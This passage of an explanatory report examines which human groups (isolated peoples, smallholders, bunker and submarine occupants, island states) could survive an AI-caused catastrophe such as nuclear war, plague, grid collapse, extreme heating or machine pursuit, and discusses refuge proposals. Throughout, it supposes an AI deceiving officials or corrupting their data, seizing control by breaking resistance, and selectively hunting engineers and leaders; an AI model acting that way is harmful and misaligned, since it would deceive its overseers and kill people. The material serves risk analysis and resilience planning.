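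If the attack followed the usual pattern, whole industrial regions in places such as Brazil, Argentina and Australia would remain undamaged, leaving survivors there with factories, ports and engineers. People in the north who survived the cold would find much less worth repairing.

### Disease

RAND took disease more seriously than nuclear war as a route to extinction. The team couldn't rule it out, but they also couldn't determine whether it was likely. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand would be enough to revive the species eventually. The main obstacle to killing everyone is that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. The AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them some other way.

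People could survive a plague by luck or resistance, or because it never reached them. If one person in 10,000 lived through infection, a city of ten million would have about a thousand survivors and a town of 10,000 might have one. These survivors would have a wide mix of skills and more buildings, tools and tinned food than they could use, but most would have lost their families and might not find another living person for weeks. A village the disease never reached would still have its families, leaders and working fields. For at least the first few years, 500 people in such a village would probably be better off than 500 people spread across a continent.

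In their review, Jehn and colleagues find that subsistence farmers and small remote communities may withstand pandemics well, while poor countries and countries at war tend to suffer more. Many remote communities are in poor countries, so both findings can apply to the same people. A village days from the nearest road is less likely to catch a disease, but it has no hospital if it does. Access to medicine might matter more in an ordinary pandemic, but if doctors could do almost nothing about the disease, survival would depend almost entirely on avoiding infection.

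Islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people during COVID-19, compared with 194 elsewhere, even though their health systems were generally weaker. This was largely because they could control who arrived. Such controls work only if a government imposes them before the disease gets in, and an AI that could deceive officials or corrupt their data might delay them by days or weeks, until it was too late. A sealed bunker likewise doesn't protect someone who is already infected when they enter.

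Disease leaves almost all buildings and machines intact, but the machines need people to run them. Jehn and colleagues include a sufficiently deadly pandemic among the possible causes of a worldwide loss of infrastructure, because workers would be too ill or too frightened to come in. The survivors would then face that loss as a second disaster, which could also happen without any disease.

### Loss of power and supply networks

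A loss of electricity kills few people directly, but it stops water pumps, refrigerators, hospitals, petrol stations and the factories that make fertiliser. People then die of thirst, infection, untreated illness and hunger. Jehn and colleagues say that cities quickly become "death traps" because they depend on a constant supply of food and other goods from outside. An AI might cause such a failure on purpose through a cyberattack, or as a side effect of something else. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down power and water systems far from any explosion.

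Estimates of the deaths are much cruder than the famine models. An often-quoted figure comes from a 2008 congressional hearing with William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can wreck electronics over a wide area. A congressman described a novel in which 90 per cent of Americans die within a year of such an attack, and Graham said this was in the correct range. He reasoned that most of the country's 300 million people didn't live in a way that let them feed themselves, and that perhaps 30 million could survive in a basically rural economy.

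That is a guess about how many people the land could support, and it assumes that the power stays off and no useful help arrives. Thirty million is about the population of the United States in 1860. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since modern crops yield far more and much more land is cleared. It may also be too optimistic about the first year, because Americans in 1860 had horses, ploughs and lifelong practice in using them. The figure can't be applied to the whole world, because a 90 per cent death rate is conceivable in a country where few people farm but not in a district where most families already grow their own food by hand.

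Infrastructure collapse is the hazard that most clearly favours people who live without industry. Jehn and colleagues expect regions that use little fertiliser or pesticide to keep producing about as much food as they do now after such a collapse. Many of the world's smallholders farm this way. Their harvests may be poor and leave little to spare in ordinary times, but they would lose much less when deliveries stop.

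Among industrial societies, the less modern ones can also have an advantage. Ukraine went back to running its grid by hand after Russian attacks disrupted the digital controls, which many newer grids couldn't do. Cuba has coped with long shortages of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. But a small loss of industrial capacity can cause a much larger fall in production. Jehn and colleagues report that destroying about 30 per cent of Japan's industrial capacity in the Second World War cut its production by about 80 per cent.

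This kind of catastrophe leaves more intact than any other. The power stations are still there and the people who know how to run them are alive at the start, but the system has to be restarted before those people starve or leave. Engineers would need working communications to coordinate a restart. If the AI that caused the failure was still active, they would also need controls it couldn't reach through a network. A region that restored power within weeks might lose relatively few people, whereas one still without power after two years might have nobody left who could restore it.

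### Extreme heating

RAND doesn't regard ordinary climate change as an extinction threat, even if an AI made it worse. Vermeer expects people would find new places to live, at the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He says enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The RAND report calls this a true extinction threat that could falsify the team's hypothesis. It also says it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing it, and that nobody could do it by accident.

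The safest places during extreme heating would differ from the safest places after a nuclear war. The tropics, the Gulf and sub-Saharan Africa are the most exposed to extreme heat, while the cold regions where people would starve in a nuclear winter would stay habitable longest. Many subsistence communities live in hot places and would suffer early. They would struggle to reach cold regions such as Siberia, and their knowledge of local plants, animals and seasons would be much less useful there.

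Shelters could keep people cool and fed while their power and stocks lasted, but no shelter could plausibly outlast gases that stay in the air for centuries. Buildings, mines and machines would survive largely undamaged, but they would be of very little use to people who had nowhere to grow food. At the extreme RAND describes, heating is the only one of the three hazards it studied that neither distance nor self-sufficiency would protect against.

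### Machines that look for survivors

Machines could search for particular people, whereas war, disease, blackouts and heat mostly kill people because of where they are or what they depend on. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, considers swarms of lethal autonomous weapons and, according to a summary, the barriers and disincentives to using them. There is no record of anything like a worldwide search for survivors, so most of the argument about it is theoretical.

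In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND was wrong to treat extinction as something an AI must achieve in one attack. It argues that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everybody. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI could similarly take control by showing its strength and breaking organised resistance, it argues, and could then kill everyone by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also objects that RAND had no reason to suppose an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods.

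One reader replied that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that might cause extinction, and that the Observatory should give a concrete example of another such technique. The Observatory answered, citing past genocides, that control makes killing easy even with simple technology. It added that an AI in permanent control would be in no hurry, since it might have billions of years.

The criticism is right about how long the threat could last. Isolation protects a community from an epidemic that ends within a few years, but it would protect much less well against an AI that could wait for people to come out, or return every decade to check. The criticism also weakens RAND's requirement that the AI hide what it is doing until it is too late, because after a successful takeover nobody would be left to hide from.

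The Dutch example is less convincing about which populations an AI could reach. The Dutch had a government that could surrender on their behalf, and they lived in a small, flat country with good roads and thorough population records. Even if every government on Earth submitted to an AI, that would not give it access to a band of forest foragers whom no official had ever counted. To kill them, the AI would still have to find them. Control would make a search possible and remove the deadline, but the search would still require working machines in a great many places and some reason to go to the trouble.

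At the death rate in the Rotterdam comparison, the whole world would submit after about a million deaths. Nearly everyone would still be alive when the AI's rule began, including almost all the engineers, doctors and farmers. Whether most of them later died would depend much more on the AI's motives than on how hard they were to kill.

If there were a search for survivors, being hard to notice would protect people more than being remote. Fields, boats, smoke and electric light are visible from the air. A few families moving under a forest canopy would be harder to find than a larger, better-fed village with cleared gardens. People hiding in a ruined city would have plenty of cover but would have to keep coming out for food and water.

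### When the attacker chooses its victims

People survive an indiscriminate hazard for reasons unrelated to what they might do next. A fishing village survives a war because it is far from the missiles and catches its own food. Good shelters and technical skill also help. A bunker keeps out fallout, and an engineer who can get a water pump working may save a neighbourhood.

An AI that selected its targets would probably begin with the people most able to resist it or rebuild. Government bunkers hold officials who could organise a counterattack, and submarines may carry nuclear weapons. A refuge with tools, seeds and a technical library is meant to help its occupants rebuild, and anyone who could restart a power station or build a computer might one day help to make a rival AI. The supplies and skills that would help these people most after an earthquake or a plague would therefore make them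 priority targets. A fishing village would be a low priority because it could do little to resist the AI or rebuild what it had destroyed.

A selective attack would leave an unusually bad mix of survivors for recovery. Beckstead worries that isolated peoples would struggle to restore industry, and a selective attack would make this harder by killing others who might have taught them. It could also leave fewer technicians than a much deadlier plague that struck at random, since a plague that killed 99 per cent of people would still spare about one power engineer in a hundred.

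An AI could be only so selective about whom it killed. It could easily identify official shelters and senior scientists from records, but it would have trouble identifying a retired mechanic with hand tools or a farmer who can make charcoal. Many useful people would escape because nobody had recorded their skills. The AI's weapons might also kill many people it was not targeting. If it destroyed a city to kill the engineers, everyone else there would die too.

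The RAND report says a capable adversary might realistically use several methods in succession, and that a pathogen could be less lethal and still cause extinction if nuclear strikes followed on the remaining population centres. Jehn and colleagues found no place on Earth that withstands every kind of global catastrophe. Isolation keeps out both disease and help, and an industrial base that can produce emergency food usually depends on networks that can fail. A country can reasonably hope that the natural hazard it handles worst won't happen, but an attacker could find out which kind of catastrophe that country handles worst and cause it. Separate refuges might then all fail from a single cause. RAND notes that even if the AI stopped early, a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

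The table shows roughly how each means would affect the four groups. The entries for pursuit are the least certain because they depend heavily on the AI's goals.

| Means | Remote subsistence communities | People in shelters | Urban remnants | Island states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, cold and famine | Mostly safe from blast; worst hunger in the far north, better chances in the tropics and south | Good protection from fallout unless targeted; the cold may outlast their food | Heavy losses from blast, then from hunger | Best in the Southern Hemisphere; worse for allies of nuclear powers and heavy importers |
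| Disease | Good while nobody brings it in; little medical care if someone does | Good if they seal the doors before infection arrives | A few scattered survivors among undamaged buildings | Good if they close their borders early |
| Loss of power and supplies | The least affected | Good until fuel, food or spare parts run out | Very heavy losses unless power returns quickly | Depends on their own food, fuel and spare parts |
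| Pursuit by machines | Probably last in line, but almost defenceless if found | Early targets if the AI knows where they are | Known officials and technicians first; others may escape notice | Early targets while their government and industry still work |
| Extreme heating | Hot regions suffer first; cold ones last longest | Safe only while power and stocks last | Die as farming fails, unless they can reach cooler land | Cooler islands last longer; none is safe at the extreme |

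## Remote subsistence communities

The people who would lose least if power and deliveries stopped include small bands in the Amazon who avoid outsiders, foragers and herders who trade with their neighbours, and about two billion people on small farms. These groups differ greatly in size and isolation. The isolated peoples probably number in the tens of thousands at most, and many of the farmers live within reach of roads, markets and cities.

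### Peoples who avoid contact

*Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), by the indigenous rights campaign group Survival International, gives the most detailed count. It lists at least 196 peoples or groups, in ten countries, who avoid outsiders and have no permanent relationship with them. Brazil has 124 of these groups, and more than 95 per cent of the total live in the Amazon. The others live in the dry forests of the Chaco in South America, in Indonesia and West Papua, and on India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands.

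Survival's researchers counted a group that was not already widely known only if they had at least two well-tested direct accounts or evidence verified by the relevant government. Sometimes the only traces are footprints, abandoned shelters, gardens and traps. The total of 196 also mixes separate groups with whole peoples. Brazil counts every separate group, so its isolated Yanomami count as eight, while up to five Yanomami groups across the border in Venezuela count as one people. Counting groups everywhere would raise the total, and unconfirmed reports from countries such as Suriname and Malaysia could bring it to 225. Survival's estimate in 2000 was only 70, and the increase since then reflects better information rather than population growth.

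The 196 uncontacted groups range from a few people to several hundred. About 750 Mashco Piro live in Peru and about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa in Indonesia. Nobody has a reliable headcount for all the groups, but if they averaged 50 to 100 people each, they would total roughly 10,000 to 20,000.

*Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016) used satellite images to follow the clearings of eight isolated Amazonian groups over 10 to 14 years. It estimated population at about nine people per cleared hectare. One group had around 400 people and was growing. The other seven each had fewer than 120 people and showed no sizable growth, and the researchers consider them critically endangered.

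The researchers found these villages in free online imagery, so an AI could find them the same way. But a satellite fire sensor detected burning only at the largest site.

Survival describes the vast majority of these peoples as nomads who live mostly by hunting and gathering, while Walker and colleagues think most isolated Amazonian groups live in semi-permanent villages and grow crops, though their satellite method is more likely to find groups that garden. They also suspect that outside pressure has driven several peoples, including the Mashco Piro, to give up gardening for a more mobile life. Communities hiding from machines might do the same, and would then have to recover farming as well as everything that depends on it.

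All these peoples can feed and house themselves and treat their sick without regular supplies from outside. Most have metal tools, which they trade for with other indigenous groups, take from neighbouring settlements, or find abandoned or washed ashore. Losing these sources would make clearing forest much slower, though a collapse would leave plenty of scrap metal for anyone willing to fetch it.

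Isolation has already helped one people survive a large natural disaster. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed almost 230,000 people, and North Sentinel Island was one of the first places it hit. Two days later, an Indian Coast Guard helicopter flew over the island, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at it. The crew saw no sign that the Sentinelese had been harmed.

### Foragers and herders who trade

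Many more peoples hunt and gather but have regular contact with others. In their introduction to a book on foragers and their neighbours, Ikeya and Hitchcock (2016) count at least 150 such peoples in Asia, 200 in Africa and 90 in South America, though these figures include some who gave up foraging fairly recently. The Mlabri of Laos and Thailand number a few hundred, while more than 70,000 Baka live in Central Africa.

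Far fewer people could live by foraging than belong to these groups. EBSCO's *Hunting and Gathering Societies* reports a 2003 estimate of about 1.3 million hunter-gatherers, of whom only 170,000 to 218,000 still lived that way. About 1,000 people in Tanzania identify as Hadza, but according to *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers*, only about 300 get most of their calories from wild food. They live in camps of 20 to 30 people that move every six to eight weeks. Another study of the Hadza, *Oral health in transition*, puts the number of full-time foragers at only about 150 and adds that no population in Africa now lives on wild food alone.

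Many foragers depend on farmers for part of their diet. Ikeya and Hitchcock describe foragers trading meat, honey and other forest products for crops, cloth, pottery and metal tools. Anthropologists have long debated whether people could live in a tropical rainforest without farmed starches such as manioc. If people can't, a plague that killed the farmers but missed the foragers could leave the survivors hungry. They might take over the abandoned fields, since some peoples have moved back and forth between foraging and farming.

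Estimates of the number of herders, or pastoralists, vary even more. *New report makes the investment case for the world's rangelands* (2026), from the United Nations desertification body (UNCCD), gives 500 million. *Pastoralism*, a page from the French agricultural research centre CIRAD, says more than 200 million people depend directly on herding for food and income. The gap is unsurprising, because the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) warns in an interview with one of its directors, *In a world searching for solutions* (2026), that worldwide data are scarce and that countries collect them in different ways.

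Herders live in places such as the Sahel, East Africa, Central Asia and Mongolia. Some move their animals more than 800 kilometres between seasons, using little or no fossil fuel, and treat sick animals with local plants. Their animals would give survivors milk, meat, hides and transport without any factory. But many herders sell animals to buy grain, and a herd large enough to support a family through trade may be too small to feed that family by itself.

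### Small farms

Smallholders are the largest of these groups. FAO's *The economic lives of smallholder farmers* (2015) estimates that about two-thirds of the developing world's three billion rural people, or about two billion, live in some 475 million households with less than two hectares of land. FAO's later *Small family farmers produce a third of the world’s food* counts more than 608 million farms worldwide. About 84 per cent of them are smaller than two hectares, and together these cover only about 11 per cent of the world's farmland.

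Many smallholders are not self-sufficient. Nearly 98 per cent of farmers in China work less than two hectares, but many of them buy fertiliser, sell crops and have relatives with city jobs. A village in the highlands of New Guinea may grow nearly all its own food and sell very little. Farmers in both places have useful skills, but the Chinese farmers would have to change much more if the shops closed.

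Phones and cash would become unusable first. This would seriously affect families whose harvest doesn't last the year, because they buy food in the hungry months with money from casual work, small trade or relatives. Medicines would run out soon afterwards, including malaria drugs, antibiotics and vaccines for children and livestock. Without fuel or electricity, farmers would have to grind grain by hand, and those who irrigate from deep wells, as many do in northern India, could lose most of a dry-season crop.

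Seed would be a bigger problem where farmers grow hybrid maize, because its yield drops sharply when they replant its grain. Wheat and most rice breed true, so farmers can save part of one harvest and plant it the next year. Farmers who still keep local maize varieties could share them, if anyone could travel.

Losing nitrogen fertiliser would reduce the next harvest. Manure, beans and fallowing can replace some of it, but they require animals or spare land, and a family with half a hectare in a crowded river delta may have neither. Hoes, knives and ploughs, by contrast, last for years, and a village smith can make new ones from scrap.

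Rodriguez estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers, and expects that at least 10 per cent of them could carry on without industrial systems. In her scenario of a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, including half of these farmers, that leaves at least 50 to 100 million who could carry on. The 10 per cent minimum is a judgement rather than a measurement.

A rough calculation suggests it may be low if the only problem is a lack of supplies. Our World in Data and FAO both estimate that farms under two hectares produce about a third of the world's food, well below the often-repeated 70 to 80 per cent. Their households make up about a quarter of humanity. If their yields fell by half, they would produce a sixth of today's food for a quarter of today's people, or two-thirds of the present average per person. The world's food supply is nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person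 a day, so they would have about 2,000. That is barely enough, even if they ate everything they grew and shared it evenly. They wouldn't, so people in some districts would starve while others had plenty.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that 100 million to one billion people could go on feeding themselves, before subtracting anyone the catastrophe itself killed. These figures are a tenth of Rodriguez's lower estimate and half of her higher one. If an AI or its weapons killed 99 per cent of these farmers, one to ten million would remain, which is still far more than all the world's practising foragers.

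These figures apply only if farmers keep their land and harvest, and hungry people leaving the cities could take both. They could not all turn to foraging. Rodriguez cites an estimate that the Earth could support only about ten million hunter-gatherers, compared with perhaps three billion people under advanced subsistence farming. A farming village a day's walk from a large city might therefore be in more danger than a poorer one in the mountains.

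### Diseases from outside

When isolated communities come into contact with outsiders, epidemics can kill many of their members. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. In the median case, 18 per cent of a population of 180 died within a year. The mean death rate was 25 per cent, and rates ranged from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent. Measles, influenza and malaria accounted for three-quarters of the outbreaks.

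Survival International gives a much grimmer figure. Three-quarters of the Brazilian Amazon's indigenous peoples that survived contact lost more than 80 per cent of their population. Both figures can be right, because the epidemics came one after another, about seven years apart on average. Six epidemics that each killed a quarter of those still alive would leave 18 per cent of the original population, ignoring births. Contact usually brought violence and loss of land as well. The Nambikwara lost 90 per cent of their people between 1948 and 1956, according to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil in Facing the Covid-19 Pandemic*. Colonial rule in the Andaman Islands reduced the Great Andamanese from almost 7,000 people to about 50.

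Disease after first contact is dangerous partly because people lack immunity and partly because everyone falls ill together, leaving nobody to fetch food or look after the children. Nursing can therefore save many lives. Hill, who was present soon after several first contacts, reports that only one of 25 people died when missionaries and anthropologists treated and fed a band of Ache in Paraguay in 1978. Missionaries cared for the Yora in Peru for up to six months, but when they went on leave, dozens of people died within a few weeks. Even good preparation doesn't always prevent deaths. The Brazilian official Sydney Possuelo took doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter to meet the Arara in 1981, and people still died.

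Death rates fall as a people gains experience of outside diseases. Walker and colleagues fit the yearly death rate in an epidemic, m, to the number of years since peaceful contact, t:

m = 0.26 × e^(−0.036t)

The death rate from epidemics starts at 26 per cent after contact and halves about every 19 years, though the curve explains only about a fifth of the variation between epidemics. Later contacts have also been less deadly, and the model predicts that 10 per cent of people would die after a contact in 2015, compared with 24 per cent in 1963. But people fleeing a catastrophe would bring few vaccines or antibiotics, so the 1963 figure is probably a better guide to what would happen if they reached an isolated village.

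The first few years would be the most dangerous. The statistician Maurice Bartlett found in the 1950s that measles circulated constantly only in cities of more than about 250,000 people, and that in towns under about 10,000 it died out until someone brought it back. If only small, scattered groups survived, measles would probably disappear. Influenza could still return from birds or pigs, and a person can carry tuberculosis for decades before falling ill. An isolated people that avoided strangers for five years would escape only some of these diseases.

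Communities that survive the epidemics can recover quickly. Walker and colleagues report that within a decade of contact, Amazonian populations were growing by nearly 4 per cent a year, fast enough to double in about 18 years. The epidemics had mostly killed infants and the old, so a large share of the survivors could have children.

### Land and weather

Some of these peoples may not survive until an AI catastrophe. Survival International judges that more than 90 of the 196 uncontacted groups could disappear within ten years if current activities on their land continue. Logging threatens about 64 per cent of the groups whose situation it could assess, and mining 41 per cent. Survival campaigns against these industries, but Walker, Kesler and Hill, who disagree with it about contact, are just as pessimistic about the smaller groups in their satellite study. A collapse of world trade would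 remove much of the reason to cut timber or dig for gold in the Amazon, so any remaining groups might be safer afterwards, unless refugees moved onto their land.

Herders are losing land too. *Climate change could destroy half of the world's grazing land by 2100*, in The Annapurna Express, describes a study that estimates 36 to 50 per cent of the land with a suitable climate for grazing could be lost by the end of the century, affecting more than 100 million pastoralists. A single bad year can also ruin herders. Kenya's rains failed almost completely in late 2025, and *Livestock surge puts Africa's grasslands under severe strain, study warns*, in Down To Earth, reports that the drought hit herding districts especially hard. In Mongolia, severe winters known as dzud kill huge numbers of animals.

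In a bad year, farmers and herders today can often get food aid, sell animals in another region or find work in a town. After a collapse, they could rely only on their own stores and their neighbours. A drought that now causes debt and hunger could kill or drive out everyone in a district. Droughts would be unlikely to do this on every continent at once unless the catastrophe had also changed the climate.

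### What they could rebuild

All these communities would most likely go on living much as they do now, with fewer bought goods and more early deaths. They differ greatly in what else they could do. An isolated Amazonian band of 80 people has no writing and too few members to support a full-time potter. Herders can carry goods and news over long distances. A cluster of farming villages in India or Kenya would probably include teachers, nurses, mechanics, smiths and many people who can read, so it could plausibly restore pre-industrial crafts and trade within a generation or two.

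Industry would need many more specialists, enough surplus food to support them, and trade over a wide area. It might also need an unusual culture. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that the industrial revolution grew out of beliefs that spread among a small educated elite in Europe between about 1500 and 1700.

Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Earlier societies invented many excellent techniques but understood little about why they worked, so they found it hard to keep improving them. Then followers of the English philosopher Francis Bacon came to believe that studying nature could make people better off, and that scholars should work toward that goal. They exchanged results across borders by letter and in print, and gained their reputations by persuading one another.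 Europe's division into rival states helped, because thinkers could escape persecution by moving to another ruler's territory. Britain also had enough skilled craftsmen to turn ideas into working machines.

If Mokyr is right, survivors could have plenty of food, iron and people but remain farmers for thousands of years. Most people in eighteenth-century Britain had no part in the culture he describes either, so his argument isn't specific to today's subsistence farmers. On his account, a few thousand people who read, experiment and argue with one another could matter more than millions of extra farmers.

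Other historians give culture a smaller role. Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers with fuel were profitable in Britain but would have lost money elsewhere. Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China were about as well off as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England pulled ahead because it had conveniently located coal and could draw on land in the Americas. Survivors would have no colonies, and the easiest coal would already be gone, so both explanations suggest that they would find it harder to industrialize than Britain did.

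A more hopeful reply to Mokyr's argument is that survivors could copy existing technology instead of inventing it. Japan industrialised within a few decades of 1868 without first producing its own Bacon or Newton. Survivors would know that engines and electric motors are possible, and might have broken ones to take apart. This weakens Mokyr's argument considerably as a forecast, because much of the knowledge that took Europeans centuries to find would be in any school physics book. But Japan already had widespread literacy and busy commercial towns. It could also buy foreign machines and hire foreign engineers, whereas a farming district would have no engineers to hire, even if it had textbooks.

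### Whether they would want industry

Some peoples have seen other ways of life and rejected them. *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* notes that foragers still occupied a third of the globe in 1500, and quotes the geographer Jared Diamond as saying that many had watched their neighbours farm and refused to do the same. Wamaxuá Awá, who left the Brazilian forest in 2009, told Survival International that he would tell relatives still living there, "Don't leave! Stay in the forest."

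Some people in these communities do want outside goods or a more settled life. Interviews by Hill and his colleagues after contact found that people had stayed isolated mostly because they feared being killed or enslaved, and that they wanted steel tools and new ideas. About 15 per cent of people in Hadza camps move each year to a more settled life with more farmed food. Wanting tools or farmed food is still very different from wanting factories.

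Beckstead lists isolated peoples alongside bunkers and submarines as refuges that already exist unintentionally. This fairly describes their chances of survival, but it can lead people to treat them as a reserve population whose purpose is to rebuild what others lost. They have no duty to do so, and a foraging people that outlived industrial society would not have failed if it never industrialized.

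Teaching isolated peoples to restore industry, or recruiting them for a refuge as Hanson's proposal might require, would mean contacting them, and contact has often killed most of the people it reached. Protecting their land without contact avoids this risk. José Carlos Meirelles, a Brazilian official who spent 20 years guarding the territory of uncontacted groups without approaching them, reported in 2010 that their population had grown.

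## Bunkers, submarines and purpose-built refuges

People in a shelter live on stored supplies, and once those run out they have to come outside and feed themselves, whereas a subsistence community could survive by carrying on much as before. Governments, navies and rich families built most of today's shelters to protect particular people, and hardly anyone has chosen the occupants for what they could rebuild.

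### Who would be inside

At least nine countries, including the United States, Russia and France, have bunkers meant to keep a government running through a war. Beckstead names Cheyenne Mountain, Mount Weather and Raven Rock among the American ones, but most of the details are secret. The occupants would mainly be senior officials, military officers, communications staff and guards. They would probably be older than average and mostly men (Mount Weather was originally an all-male facility). Many would be skilled at running organisations that might no longer exist, so the technicians who maintain the generators might be more useful. Beckstead also warns that missiles could strike before the officials reached the bunkers. In 2015 he found that government and private shelters generally held no more than about a year's food.

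Switzerland has tried to provide shelter for every resident. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters* (2025) counts about nine million places in 370,000 shelters, slightly more than one per resident. Coverage varies by canton and is 107 per cent in Bern but 76 per cent in Geneva, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* (2026). Most shelters are not ready for immediate use because their owners store wine or hold parties in them, and the owners have five days to clear them when ordered to. Each occupant gets at least one square metre of floor, and up to 30 people share a dry toilet. One of the largest shelters, the Sonnenberg bunker in Lucerne, was meant to hold 20,000 people, a third of the city's population at the time, according to NPR's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers* (2026).

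The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population* now tells people to bring their own food to the Swiss bunkers, although Beckstead repeated a report that the bunkers hold four and a half months' worth. The office also advises every household to keep a week's food and nine litres of water per person. It plans for repeated stays of a few hours to a few days, though it says people could technically stay for weeks. Swissinfo gives 14 days as the usual design limit for the air supply, based on how quickly fallout loses its radioactivity.

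The Swiss shelters have the most ordinary mix of people, since they take whoever lives nearby. At national averages, a shelter for 200 would hold children, pensioners, about one doctor and perhaps three people who work on farms. It could save nearly all of them from blast and fallout, but they would be outside again within weeks, before the worst of any famine. Sweden and Finland come closest to the Swiss system, with 7.2 million and 3.4 million shelter places in a Swissinfo comparison from about 2006.

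A nuclear submarine makes its own electricity, oxygen and fresh water, so food is usually the first thing to run out. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, count 130 to 150 of these vessels worldwide and guess that 35 to 70 are at sea at any moment. With 100 to 150 people on each, that would be somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 people. The longest known stay underwater is about three months. An American Ohio-class submarine carries 155 people and 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. If the navy replaced the missiles with supplies, at 5 kilograms per person per day, they would last

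(24 × 59,000) / (155 × 5) ≈ 1,827 days,

or five years. Turchin and Green think that is also about the longest a submarine could keep working without an overhaul in port.

Submarine crews are mostly young and include machinists, electricians and reactor operators, whose skills would be rare among survivors. They include no farmers and few women. The US Navy opened its submarines to women in 2010 and by 2016 had selected 50 for the Ohio class. Each Ohio-class submarine has two crews that take turns at sea, so it would have had only a few women aboard at a time. More women serve now, and in 2024 the navy commissioned the USS New Jersey, the first submarine it had designed for a mixed crew. Turchin and Green suggest making half of every crew female and adding seeds, textbooks and a few tonnes of tools, which would cost very little compared with a new refuge.

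About a thousand people spend the winter at research stations in Antarctica, and several thousand spend the summer there. Many of them are mechanics, carpenters, cooks and doctors who keep the stations running. A plague that spread during the southern winter would probably not reach them. But Turchin and Green don't count the stations as independent of the outside world. Fuel and food come by ship or plane, nobody can farm the ice, and the staff would have to find their own way to another continent before their supplies ran out.

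Private shelters are the hardest to count. Beckstead's figures come from two American sellers and date from 2010 to 2012. Radius Engineering had built 1,100 shelters and estimated that 10,000 people had access to one. It advertised models that would protect 8 to 200 adults for six months to five years. Vivos had 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places, each with a year's food, and offered a vault for sperm and eggs. Owners have good reason to keep newer shelters secret, so the current number is unknown.

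Little is publicly known about technology executives' shelters. Mark Zuckerberg's estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai includes an underground space of about 5,000 square feet, which he has compared to a basement. The journalist Karen Hao writes in her 2025 book *Empire of AI* that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told colleagues they would build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence. She doesn't report that anyone built it. Such a shelter would typically house its owner, the owner's family, guards and household staff. Money might be worthless by then, so the owner could lose authority over the guards, who would have the weapons, and the staff, who would know how everything worked.

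### Proposals for something better

None of these places is a refuge in the full sense. Hanson argues for building refuges by asking how many people would have to survive together for humanity to continue, with 100 as his assumed reference point. In his model, the chance that a disaster leaves fewer than L people alive is proportional to L^0.41. If 50 people were enough instead of 100, the chance of extinction would fall by about a quarter (0.5^0.41 ≈ 0.75). He suggests that a refuge with a sperm bank might cut the number needed from 1,000 to 10, and says this would be like making such disasters fifty times rarer, but his formula gives a factor of only about seven (100^0.41 ≈ 6.6). The exponent comes from deaths in past wars, which killed only a small part of humanity, so these figures are illustrations at best.

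Hanson cares more about whether humanity survives than how quickly it recovers. He reckons that 100 people living close together could bring humanity back to its present numbers and productivity within 20,000 years, and he thinks it matters little on a cosmic scale whether recovery takes a thousand years or a hundred thousand. He would therefore put foragers and subsistence farmers in a refuge instead of engineers. They couldn't hunt or plough while they waited underground, so he suggests rotating them in from a protected region where they could keep practising. He would also test the idea by isolating people near a refuge for long periods to see whether they could return to a simple way of life.

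Jason Matheny makes a similar case in a 2007 paper that Beckstead quotes. He knew of no refuge that was self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied, and thought that even thousands of years of slow repopulation would be a small setback compared with extinction. An article published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, concedes that Biosphere 2, the sealed experimental habitat in Arizona, "may inspire giggles", but repeats the proposal.

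The philosopher Karim Jebari's *Existential Risks* (2014) gives the most detailed plan, an underground refuge for about 150 people aged 18 to 40, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and a store of frozen fertilised eggs. Jebari chose 150 because the anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that a person can maintain stable relationships with that many people. The refuge would always be occupied, since people who rushed in after a plague had started might bring it with them. New occupants would spend several weeks in quarantine and then serve for about a year.

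They would have supplies for at least a few decades, with vegetables grown in water, fish raised in tanks and a small nuclear reactor. Jebari would add solar panels, machines for making parts, practical manuals and a large library for the return to the surface. He compares the cost to an Ohio-class submarine's, about $2 billion, but says it might be ten times higher. He roughly estimates that a Moon colony for 80 people would cost $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year to run.

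Jebari would choose the occupants by lottery, as American courts choose jurors, after screening out people likely to cope badly. A lottery is fair, but in a rich country it would select very few farmers or machinists, so a small permanent crew of engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists would have to teach the other occupants. Jebari already wants everyone to practise gardening, medicine and mechanics, mainly because boredom is dangerous in a confined group. In Biosphere 2, where food was short and oxygen fell, the crew became depressed and split into factions.

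### Beckstead's doubts

Beckstead treats building a refuge as a bet that three things will happen:

1. There is a global catastrophe.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
3. They can then help civilization recover when people outside could not do so without them.

If any of these conditions fails, he sees no special case for the refuge. He sets aside how likely each catastrophe is and asks which would meet the second and third.

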